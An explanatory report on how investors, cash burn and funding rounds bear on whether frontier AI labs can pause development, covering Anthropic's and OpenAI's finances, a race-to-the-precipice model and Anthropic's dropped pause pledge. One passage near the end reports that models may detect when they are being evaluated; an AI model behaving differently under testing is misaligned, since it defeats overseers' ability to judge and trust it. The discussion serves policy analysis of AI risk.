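# How investors, cash burn and fundraising weigh on an AI company's choice to slow down, compared with the pressures on governments

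## How frontier AI companies are financed, and what slowing down can mean

A frontier lab is a company, or a unit of one, that trains the most capable general AI models. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude) are standalone labs, while Google and Meta run theirs inside much larger businesses. Training and running these models takes vast numbers of specialised chips, and a lab has to commit to paying for most of them well before it receives the revenue to cover them. Investors fund the shortfall, largely because they expect the lab to be among the leaders once the technology becomes profitable.

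Some people, including some who run AI labs, think development should slow down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for a slowdown in work on advanced models, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). Restraint here means a company's or government's choice to delay, limit or stop training or releasing an AI system that it could build. A lone pause is when one company does this while its rivals continue, and a joint pause is when all the leading companies stop at once, by agreement or by law. Governments with their own AI programs face a similar choice, but they are funded by taxes and answer to voters, while labs depend on money from investors and customers.

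### Where an investor's dollar goes

It would once have been unusual for a pension fund to invest in a young company like a frontier AI lab, since venture capital firms normally finance young companies. OpenAI needs more money than those firms can supply. It has also raised money from big technology firms, mutual funds and sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds), as Jay Ritter of the University of Florida explains in Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy*.

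An AI lab spends about half of each dollar on computing. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion of its $34.5 billion in operating expenses on computing and infrastructure between January and September 2026, or about 55 cents of each dollar, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). OpenAI paid close to half of its $34 billion in costs for 2025 to a single supplier, Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The OpenAI figure comes from an audited statement that became public through a journalist rather than a regulatory filing.

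Microsoft, Amazon and Google are cloud providers, which own data centres and rent out the machines inside. They pass much of the money they receive on to chip makers, above all Nvidia, although Google and Amazon also design their own chips. Smaller cloud companies do the same. A draft of Anthropic's prospectus (the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public) listed $86 billion for renting Nvidia chips through firms such as Nscale and Lambda, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026).

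The money can then return to where it started, because some of an AI company's investors are also its suppliers. Nvidia, AMD, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet bought shares from Anthropic in November 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*. Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and rents it computers. It has also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $15 billion in three equal parts, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing* (2026). Critics call this circular financing and worry that passing the same money around a small group of firms makes each look more valuable than outside customers alone would.

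### Why the spending comes before the revenue

A model earns nothing until a lab has trained it. Data centres add a longer delay because they take years to build, so a lab that wants capacity in 2029 has to sign contracts for it now, based on a guess about how many customers it will have by then.

Underestimating demand for computing is expensive. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's filing, customers want more computing than the company has. Anthropic therefore rents extra machines at short notice. In the third quarter of 2026 it bought $5.0 billion of this computing, at significantly higher prices than under its multi-year deals. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the quarter's operating loss mainly to this spending and to $2.0 billion of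 charges for a donation program.

Guessing high is worse, because the lab then owes rent on machines it doesn't need. Anthropic has signed about $895 billion of compute commitments, which are contracts to buy or lease computing capacity in future years. These contracts vary a lot in how binding they are. Anthropic's deal with Elon Musk's SpaceX runs through 2029, but Anthropic can end it with 90 days' notice from 2027. Its $110 billion contract with Amazon lasts until 2036. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) points out that where a contract can't be cancelled, Anthropic has to pay whether or not it uses the computers.

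All this depends on growth. To recoup what it has promised, Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). Its revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17.0 billion in the third. Nolan (2026) calculates in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that this was a rise of about 47%, compared with about 144% the quarter before.

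### Burn, loss and the rest of the vocabulary

Cash burn is how much more cash a company spends than it takes in over a given period. A lab that collects $10 billion from customers in a year and pays out $30 billion has burned $20 billion. Runway is how long the company's cash would last at that rate without new funding. With $60 billion in the bank, this lab has three years of runway.

An accounting loss is different from cash burn. Accountants try to match costs to the period they belong to, and they count changes in the value of what a company owns and owes. Suppose a company pays $10 billion upfront for servers that will last five years. Its accounts may show a cost of only $2 billion a year, so its cash burn in the first year would be far larger than its loss.

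A company can also book a loss without spending cash, as Anthropic did because of its convertible notes. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can later exchange for shares. Suppose a lender puts in $1 billion on terms that give it 1% of a company worth $100 billion. If the company's value triples, the lender's 1% is worth $3 billion. Because the note counts as a debt, the company books the $2 billion increase as a loss, even though it has paid out no cash and the increase comes from its own rise in value.

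In the first half of 2026, Anthropic reported a net loss (the loss after everything is counted) of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion. About $72.4 billion of the loss came from the rising value of convertible notes and similar instruments. Its operating loss, which excludes such items and counts only revenue and the cost of running the business, was $693 million, less than 1% of the net loss. Muppidi and Hirsch call the $72.4 billion a one-time charge, but more charges of this kind followed in the third quarter as investors valued the company even higher, and the nine-month total reached $94.3 billion, according to CNN Chile.

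Even an operating loss doesn't measure cash burn, because it includes costs, such as pay in shares, that use no cash. Anthropic's unaudited interim accounts for the third quarter show a net loss of $23.3 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, yet the company held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at both the start and the end of the quarter.

OpenAI's figures for 2025 vary just as widely. Cape Fear Advisors give an operating loss of $20.9 billion and a net loss of $60.4 billion, while Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (2026) puts cash burn at $8 billion. Marketplace reports a loss of $39 billion, which matches none of these figures, and doesn't say what it is based on. Cash burn is the figure needed to estimate how long a lab could survive a pause, but press reports often lead with one of the others.

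Run rate is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's was $81 billion at the end of October 2026, although it had booked only $33.2 billion in revenue over the first nine months of the year. When a company is growing this fast, its run rate is well above what it has earned so far, and treating it as a year's revenue assumes that customers stay.

A valuation is the price investors put on a whole company, based on what they pay for part of it. When investors put $65 billion into Anthropic in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, they bought just under 7% of it. The new price also applied to the other 93%, though nobody had paid it for those shares. Amazon raised the value of its existing Anthropic shares on its books by about $50.5 billion that quarter, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026).

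A down round is a fundraising at a lower valuation than the one before. If a lab sells shares at a $500 billion valuation this year and a $400 billion valuation the next, the earlier buyers have a paper loss of a fifth, and so do employees paid partly in shares. OpenAI now risks something similar. It is seeking new investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, but two investors told the Financial Times that it might have to list on the stock market at a lower one, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026).

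### Three kinds of lab

OpenAI depends on outside money. It expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), which relies on unnamed people familiar with the company's finances. The 2026 figure is about 80% above the company's earlier forecast. Borrowing is expensive for OpenAI because it has no credit rating from the major agencies, and it has postponed its stock market listing, so for now it has to keep raising rounds from private investors.

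Anthropic was in the same position until 19 November 2026, when its shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange. A listed company can draw on far more money than private investors hold, but it publishes its results every quarter and its shareholders can sell on any trading day. It therefore learns immediately and publicly what they think of its decisions. Anthropic still needs its shareholders. Analysts at the bank Goldman Sachs expect it to take until 2030 to bring in more cash over a year than it spends, including what it spends on investment.

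Google and Meta fund their AI work mainly from the profits of older businesses, chiefly advertising, so their labs don't depend on funding rounds of their own. But the parent companies have shareholders, and AI has become expensive enough to strain even their finances. Khaleej Times reports that Meta is trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling new shares, its largest such sale ever. SpaceX is harder to classify. It builds rockets, trains models that compete with Claude, and, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), rents supercomputers to Anthropic. It raised $75 billion on the stock market in June 2026.

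### How the funding rounds grew

A funding round is an occasion on which a private company sells a batch of new shares. The sums have grown very quickly:

- 2024: Anthropic was worth around $20 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*.
- September 2025: Anthropic raised $13 billion at a valuation of $170 billion, or $183 billion with the new money counted in. OpenAI reached $500 billion that autumn. DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, 2028’de 70 milyar dolar gelir hedefliyor* (2025) has both rounds.
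- November 2025: Nvidia and Microsoft agreed to put up to $15 billion into Anthropic at $350 billion, according to Caproasia.
- March 2026: OpenAI raised $122 billion at $852 billion, by the account of Your AI Reference (2026).
- May 2026: Anthropic raised $65 billion at $965 billion and passed OpenAI for the first time, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Of this, $15 billion was money that large cloud companies had already promised, as GIC, a Singaporean state fund that co-led the round, notes.
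- November 2026: Anthropic raised about $107 billion at roughly $1.5 trillion, counting both its public offering and a private sale to companies, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).
- Early December 2026: OpenAI was still trying to close a $20 billion round at $1.25 trillion. It had first hoped for $30 billion at $1.4 trillion, according to press reports that Tom's Hardware summarises.

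### What counts as slowing down

On the day Anthropic listed, Amodei promised in a message that the company would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. A lab can slow training and deployment separately, each by a little or a lot, and the financial cost depends heavily on which it slows.

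The cheapest way to slow down is to stop one training run. The lab loses the computing time it has already put into that model and perhaps a few months on its schedule. It keeps the chips, and if customers are waiting for capacity, as Anthropic's are, it can use some of the chips to serve them.

Stopping all frontier training is a larger step, but it doesn't hurt revenue immediately because the lab can still sell its existing models. If rivals keep training, they release better or cheaper models, and customers on short contracts can leave. Prices are under some pressure even without a pause. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters. A lab that stopped training would also have to find another use for the computing it had ordered, or pay for it to sit idle.

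A lab can instead finish a model and withhold it from the public. By then it has spent the money on training, and it forgoes the sales meant to recover it. The lab may still use the model privately, for instance to write its own software, so withholding a model does not by itself slow the lab's research.

Limiting who may use a model costs a company less than withholding it, and the savings depend on who is left out. Five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so releasing a model only to a few large companies might preserve a fair amount of its income. The same restriction would probably cost more at a lab that depends on millions of individual subscribers.

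Halting sales altogether is the only one of the five acts that would cut off income a lab already has. Anthropic would lose $17 billion in revenue a quarter and OpenAI $10 billion, while both would still have to pay salaries and fixed computing contracts. The other four acts mostly put at risk the future income that a lab hopes for and that its investors have paid for.

The effect of a pause also depends on how long it lasts and whether competitors pause too. Two weeks without training is an inconvenience, but a lab that stops for a year while competitors carry on could lose its place at the front. If every lab stops for the year, none falls behind the others, although each still has bills to pay. Hardly anyone doubts that a lab can afford to abandon one training run. People disagree about whether a company that depends on investors can stop frontier training by itself, for long enough to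 make a difference to safety, and still raise the money it needs to carry on.

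## The view that investors leave no room for a lone pause

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that by February 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no AI company could slow down by itself without regulators stepping in. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME, in an interview that Futurism quotes, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

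These executives were talking about competitors. The view that investors forbid a lone pause adds that a lab that falls behind also loses the money it would need to catch up. David Hsu, who studies technology companies at the Wharton School, comes close to this in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* when he describes Anthropic as "asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI". If investors have paid for a race, a lab that pauses is no longer doing what they paid for.

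Some of the best support for this view comes from Anthropic's prospectus. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from it that Anthropic won't slow frontier development alone. The company also claims that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. A company that has told its shareholders this would find it awkward to announce a year later that it had stopped. However, Mowshowitz warns that most of a prospectus is boilerplate.

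### How a lab that stops could fall further behind

Suppose a lab stops frontier training for a year and its rivals don't. After some months the rivals are selling better models, and customers on short contracts start to leave.

Anthropic went through a mild version of this in the third quarter of 2026 without pausing. Mowshowitz thinks it struggled against OpenAI because people disliked several of its new models and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Yet Anthropic's revenue rose by nearly half that quarter. Customers seem to notice a gap in quality within a quarter, but they don't all leave at once.

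Employees also have reasons to leave a lab that pauses. Labs pay them partly in shares, which lose value if investors expect the lab to stay behind, and a rival can offer shares that are gaining value. Staff can also threaten to leave together, as most of OpenAI's did when its board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023.

A lab that pauses alone will eventually need more money. Investors will pay less for a stake in a lab that has fallen behind than for one in a leader, so the lab must either raise less or sell a larger stake to raise the same amount. About half of a lab's spending goes on computing, so raising less leaves it with fewer chips. It then trains its next model with less computing power than its rivals, the model comes out worse, and the next funding round is even harder.

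Executives who expect this sequence won't start a pause, even if no investor has threatened them. That makes the sequence hard to test, because a company that never pauses doesn't learn how its investors would have reacted.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition can push developers into taking risks. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

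Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. In the simplest case nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. Say there are n teams and one of them trims its safety by a tiny amount:

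- Its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, because it gets s if it wins and s × (1 − e) if an equally careful rival does.
- It also accepts a slightly higher chance of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one time in n.

The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of s = µ ÷ (e × n). If that value exceeds 1, every team chooses complete safety. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams and the same µ and e, the chance of disaster is 80%.

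Information changes the result. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut corners to make up for their weakness. A team with capability x chooses a safety of x ÷ (en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team cuts its safety just far enough that the runner-up no longer finds it worthwhile to compete, so a close race is a dangerous one. With µ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

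| What teams know | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Their own capability | 56% | 67% | 72% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

In the model, ignorance is always safest, and lower enmity always reduces the danger. More teams usually increase the danger, but they can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and µ is high, meaning that skill matters much more than cutting corners. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1% with five.

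This model does not include investors, but dependence on them can be represented as a higher e. A team's payoff when a rival wins is 1 − e. That payoff is lower for a lab that relies on funding rounds than for one that funds itself, because losing the race may also prevent it from raising its next round.

Take two teams that know nothing about capabilities, with µ = 1. At e = 0.5 both choose complete safety. If the fear of losing funding raises e to 0.8, their safety drops to about 0.63 and the chance of disaster goes from zero to about 38%. I.e. making second place worth less is enough to make both teams less careful. (These values of e are invented, so only the direction matters.)

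The model doesn't support the claim that there is no room at all, though. Even at e = 1, two teams with µ = 1 keep half of their safety in the simplest case. Labs can try out one another's released models, so they are probably closest to the case where every team knows every other team's capability. In that case, the leader's safety equals its lead over the runner-up divided by e. A lead of 0.3 allows a safety of 0.6 at e = 0.5 but only 0.3 at e = 1. A leading lab that depends on investors can still be somewhat cautious, but the same lead allows it less caution.

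The model also covers only one race, while the funding loop depends on several in a row, with the loser of each starting the next with less computing power.

### Whether a stock market listing makes it worse

People have long worried that stock markets make managers short-sighted. For *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) asked managers about this directly. In 2003 they emailed a survey to 3,174 finance executives and handed out paper copies at a conference in New York. About one in ten people replied, giving answers from 401 companies, most of them publicly listed.

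The executives were asked what they might do if the quarter looked likely to end below their earnings target. *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2006), a longer account of the survey, reports that 80% would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance, and 55.3% would delay a new project even if the delay cost the company some value. It also reports that 78% would give up value for smoother earnings.

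Another question described a good project, one that would return 16% to a company whose capital cost it 12%. The executives put the chance of taking it at 80% if the company would still meet analysts' forecasts, but at 59% if taking it meant missing the forecast by ten cents a share. Many executives were worried about their careers, and one told the researchers, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job."

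What executives say in a survey may differ from what they do, as Graham and colleagues acknowledge. The bigger problem for the argument is that pressure to protect earnings can favor a slowdown. Research was among the first things these executives said they would cut, and training a frontier model is very expensive research, so a lab could protect its quarterly earnings by training less. The survey is decent evidence that executives respond to whatever shareholders watch, but that discourages a pause only if shareholders are watching growth and technical leadership more than profit. They may well be, since the younger and unprofitable companies in the survey put less weight on earnings.

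*Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) studied what companies did after listing by comparing companies that filed to list and then did so with companies that filed but withdrew. Comparing listed companies with private ones would be misleading, because companies choose when to list.

Those two groups might still differ, so Bernstein used chance movements in the NASDAQ index. A company was more likely to withdraw its offering if the index fell during the weeks when bankers were collecting orders for the shares, and such a fall had little to do with the company's research. As a check, he looked at index movements outside those weeks and found that they had no effect on later innovation.

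Going public cut the citations that a company's patents received by about 40% over the next five years, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2013). Companies produced as many patents as before, but their inventions were less novel. Inventors were also roughly 18% more likely to leave, as Dworin notes in a summary of the study, possibly because the listing had made them rich. Those who stayed became less productive, although listed companies hired new inventors and bought inventions from outside.

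Some AI safety research is slow and speculative, the kind of work that seems to suffer after a company goes public. The departures also matter for the funding loop, since a listing makes it easier for staff to sell their shares and leave. But Bernstein didn't study companies that held back a product, so his results don't show that a listed lab couldn't hold one back.

### The pledge Anthropic dropped

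Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each level required. The company promised at the time that if a model was going to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause development and deployment, alone if necessary.

Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the promise always allowed exceptions. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The second let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection.

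On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which leaves out the pledge. Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, a summary of TIME's report. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons:

- Tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which left the company with a weak case for asking others to act.
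- The US government had moved towards competitiveness and economic growth, and away from safety.
- One company could not realistically meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report whose authors judged the top standard of security against state hackers "currently not possible".

The new policy also contains the argument that if one developer paused while its competitors went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

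Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and defended it in his own name in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the old policy's next thresholds within two years. He saw no way to have the required safeguards ready by then without pausing, potentially for years, or making a similar sacrifice. He didn't expect rivals to follow, and he thought a lone pause would look like a false alarm while the evidence of danger was still ambiguous. He does think stopping alone to raise the alarm could one day be the best option.

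In place of the pledge, Anthropic keeps its existing safeguards and will adopt stronger ones if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. This resembles the leader's behavior in the race model, where a bigger lead allows more safety. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

Williams and Freund think the change has a downside, because a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and a published report admitting to high risk won't have the same effect. But they also say the old pledge gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger a pause. They were fairly negative about the new policy at first but came to agree with most of Anthropic's justification for it.

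Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention investors. Karnofsky comes closer when he says he wants the most risk reduction per unit of "business pain", but his main argument is about what rivals would do. A company might not admit it if investors were the reason. One reader, commenting under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, was astonished that people could discuss the change at length without mentioning the money Anthropic's leaders stood to make from a stock market listing. This financial stake is a fair reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that money decided the matter, especially when outsiders with no such stake find the stated reasons convincing.

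### How much of the argument depends on money

Competition could produce much of this pressure without any investors. A lab owned entirely by its founders would still lose customers to rivals that release better models, and worry about less careful developers setting the pace. Google DeepMind doesn't have to raise funding rounds, yet its chief executive also doubts that one company can slow down alone.

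A smaller or more expensive funding round only hurts a lab that needs to raise money, as OpenAI does at its current rate of spending. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed to go public and still had $131 billion of it, according to Mowshowitz, and more cash came in than went out in the first half of 2026. Yet it told investors that it wouldn't slow down alone, which suggests that a shortage of cash isn't what stops it.

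A pause takes a long time to reduce a lab's computing capacity. Labs sign contracts for capacity years ahead, so a lab that paused for three months would probably have more chips than it could use. A bad funding round would reduce capacity only some years later, and only if the lab hadn't recovered by then. This part of the loop therefore applies mainly to a long pause at a company that is short of cash.

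Staff are a more immediate problem, even for a rich lab, because a company's share price can fall on the day it announces a pause. But some employees might prefer to work for a lab that is willing to stop. Another commenter under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* claimed that people had made career decisions because of Anthropic's pledge. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this but that he had seen few specifics.

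Recursive self-improvement could make even a short pause hard to recover from. If each model speeds up work on the next, a rival that gains three months might keep pulling further ahead, and extra money might not close the gap. A lab would then have reason to fear pausing alone even if it had plenty of cash and no outside investors.

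## The view that a well-funded company can afford to wait

On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would stay under human control. In the message, which Hindustan Times prints at length, he wrote that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure" and that a stronger financial position "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing". Anthropic had just raised about $105 billion from the listing and a private share sale, on top of the roughly $132 billion it already held.

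On this view, investors can pressure a lab mainly while it needs more money from them, so a lab with plenty of cash can disappoint them and keep operating.

Anthropic has waited before. In April 2026 it restricted access to its Claude Mythos model because tests showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, and kept the original for selected partners. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* reports that the company also delayed the initial training of another new model by more than a month to protect its technology against theft.

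These waits were short, and money was not the only reason Anthropic was able to hold off the first time. Stavros Gadinis, who teaches law at Berkeley, points out in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) that the company held Mythos back when its leaders "felt they were leading the pack".

Staff also have reason to care about the share price, even when the company has plenty of cash. NPR puts the combined holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at about $232 billion, an average of roughly $44 million each. If a pause cut the share price by a tenth, the average employee would lose over $4 million on paper. Each of the seven founders, who together control most of the shareholder votes, would lose over $2 billion.

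### Income from models already on sale

A lab that stops training can keep selling its existing models. Grandhi (2026), in *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, with $2.4 billion going to serve paying customers and $6.5 billion to everything else, including training. The company's operating loss for those six months was $693 million, so saving an eighth of the $6.5 billion would have put it in profit. Its fixed computing contracts would have limited the saving, though it could have used the idle chips to serve waiting customers.

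But the income may not last. Models released in the previous six months brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter. A six-month pause would presumably cost the company a smaller share than that, because many customers who moved to newer Claude models would have stayed with the older ones if Anthropic had released nothing. Still, the figure shows how fast customers switch, and after a pause the newest model would be a rival's.

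Customers can also switch easily. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by use, and many have no long-term contract. Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* reports that Meta and Microsoft, two very large customers, have been pushing their staff towards in-house tools. Daily use of Codex, OpenAI's competing programming tool, rose tenfold in under three months.

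Prices would fall too. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that models anyone can download trail the best closed ones by about four months, as Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports. If that gap holds, a leading lab that released nothing for four months would be charging for something customers could get elsewhere for little more than the cost of running it. The lab's costs would barely fall. Anthropic warns investors that fixed costs and usage-based revenue are a dangerous combination, and that slow growth could leave it short of cash and more likely to default on its loans, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Income from existing models could pay for a pause of a few months, but it's much less certain to pay for a year.

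### Safety as a selling point

Amodei has long argued that caution is good for business. He told Fortune in 2025 that companies want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). In a September 2026 essay, he said Anthropic aims to make safety "something on which AI companies compete".

There is a sensible commercial case for waiting. A bank that lets an AI agent move money or edit its software bears the loss when the agent does something nobody asked for, so it may pay more, or wait a month longer, for a model it can trust. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), Trevor Noren of the investment research firm Sage Road Research treats misbehaving models as a threat to Anthropic's growth. Faulty releases are also expensive to undo. The New Republic's *Anthropic's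 Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes Anthropic's warning that it may have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense".

But much of the testimony that safety sells comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the claim. Even Anthropic called the returns on its safety spending unclear in a September draft of its prospectus, though it also predicted that the market would reward reliable and secure AI, according to Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*.

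Some safety measures reduce a company's revenue. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or around $2 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules, so it would have earned less if it had caught them sooner.

Customers also have little reason to pay for safety that protects somebody else. A business customer will pay for an agent that doesn't delete its files, but it gains almost nothing if the same model is less likely to help a stranger build a weapon. A lab might therefore profit from delaying a model that keeps making mistakes but lose money by delaying one that works well and is dangerous.

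### Accidents that nobody will insure

Anthropic gave 93 of the 335 pages in its public filing to risk factors, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's prospectus. Anthropic warns that a catastrophic AI accident could do more damage than any one insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover, CBS News reports. Insurers use premiums from many clients to cover the few who have accidents at once, but a single AI accident could be too large for that, and insurers have no record of past ones to help them set a price. A lab without cover has to pay for the damage itself, which gives its shareholders a financial reason to prefer a delay.

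The strength of this reason to wait depends on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose a lab is worth $1.5 trillion, a delay would take 2% off that, and an accident would take half. The delay would cost shareholders $30 billion and the accident $750 billion, so waiting is worth it to them if it cuts the chance of an accident by more than four percentage points. A delay to fix a known and serious fault could easily reduce the risk by that much, though a delay prompted by general unease might not.

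The calculation also leaves out the people most at risk. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. If an accident did $5 trillion of damage, the lab would go bankrupt and the victims would bear most of the loss. Shareholders therefore give too little weight to the worst accidents, which are the ones Amodei talks about most.

The argument is weaker still because a company that waits remains exposed to its rivals' accidents. Anthropic warns that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could set off a public backlash and new regulation that hurt Anthropic too, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. If four labs were equally likely to cause such an incident, a lab that made its own models perfectly safe would remove only about a quarter of the danger, while bearing the whole cost of the delay. It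 would still avoid the lawsuits that follow an accident of its own.

### What a lab gains by finding out more

Waiting is also useful when a lab expects to learn something in the meantime. Economists call this benefit option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more information arrives.

Say a lab has finished a model. Releasing it earns $10 billion if it is sound and loses $40 billion if it has a serious flaw. The lab thinks there is a 10% chance of such a flaw, so releasing now is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40, or $5 billion on average.

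Three months of testing would reveal any flaw, but the delay costs $2 billion in lost sales. If the model turns out to be sound, the lab releases it and earns $8 billion. If not, the lab keeps it back and earns nothing. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 8, or $7.2 billion, which beats releasing now by $2.2 billion. The result changes a lot with the assumptions:

| What the lab does | Average result |
|---|---|
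| Releases now | $5.0 billion |
| Waits, and the tests catch every flaw | $7.2 billion |
| Waits, and the tests catch half of all flaws | $5.1 billion |
| Waits, the tests catch every flaw, but the delay costs $5 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Waits, then releases whatever the tests show | $3.0 billion |

So waiting only helps if the tests are good, the delay is cheap, and the lab would really act on a bad result.

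Anthropic itself says in its draft prospectus that tests may be a poor guide to how its models behave, because models may detect when they are being evaluated. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also expects its ability to measure how well its models follow their intended goals "may decline". Some abilities are discovered only after release, so waiting longer beforehand would not reveal them.

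Another objection is that a lab learns by building. Anthropic argues that making AI safer requires more powerful AI, a claim Reuters examines in *Safer AI through more powerful models?*, published in The Business Times. If Anthropic is right, a lab that stops training gives up some of the information it was waiting for. The objection is weaker against holding back a finished model, because the lab's researchers can keep studying it. Even a training pause wouldn't stop safety research, since they can also learn from existing models.

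Money prevents only some of the harm a delay can do to a lab. If a lab is close to running out of cash, a three-month delay could lead to a failed funding round. A large bank balance removes that danger, but it doesn't stop customers from leaving for a rival in the meantime. A rich lab in a close race could still be in the fourth row of the table.

### Labs with profitable parents

Google and Meta should find it easier than anyone to wait, because their advertising businesses keep earning money when a model is late, while Anthropic gets "substantially all" of its revenue from AI. In September 2026 Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. He also implied that the industry didn't need to slow down.

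Shareholders in a well-funded company could push either way. Someone who bought shares in Google's parent for its advertising profits might be glad to see it spend less on training. But chatbots answer questions that people used to type into Google, so the same shareholder has reason to fear that falling behind in AI would also bring down the advertising business. The threat to Meta's advertising is less direct, and its shareholders may care more about what the spending brings in. Google, like Meta, is seeking new funding for its data centres, as Yeni Şafak notes.

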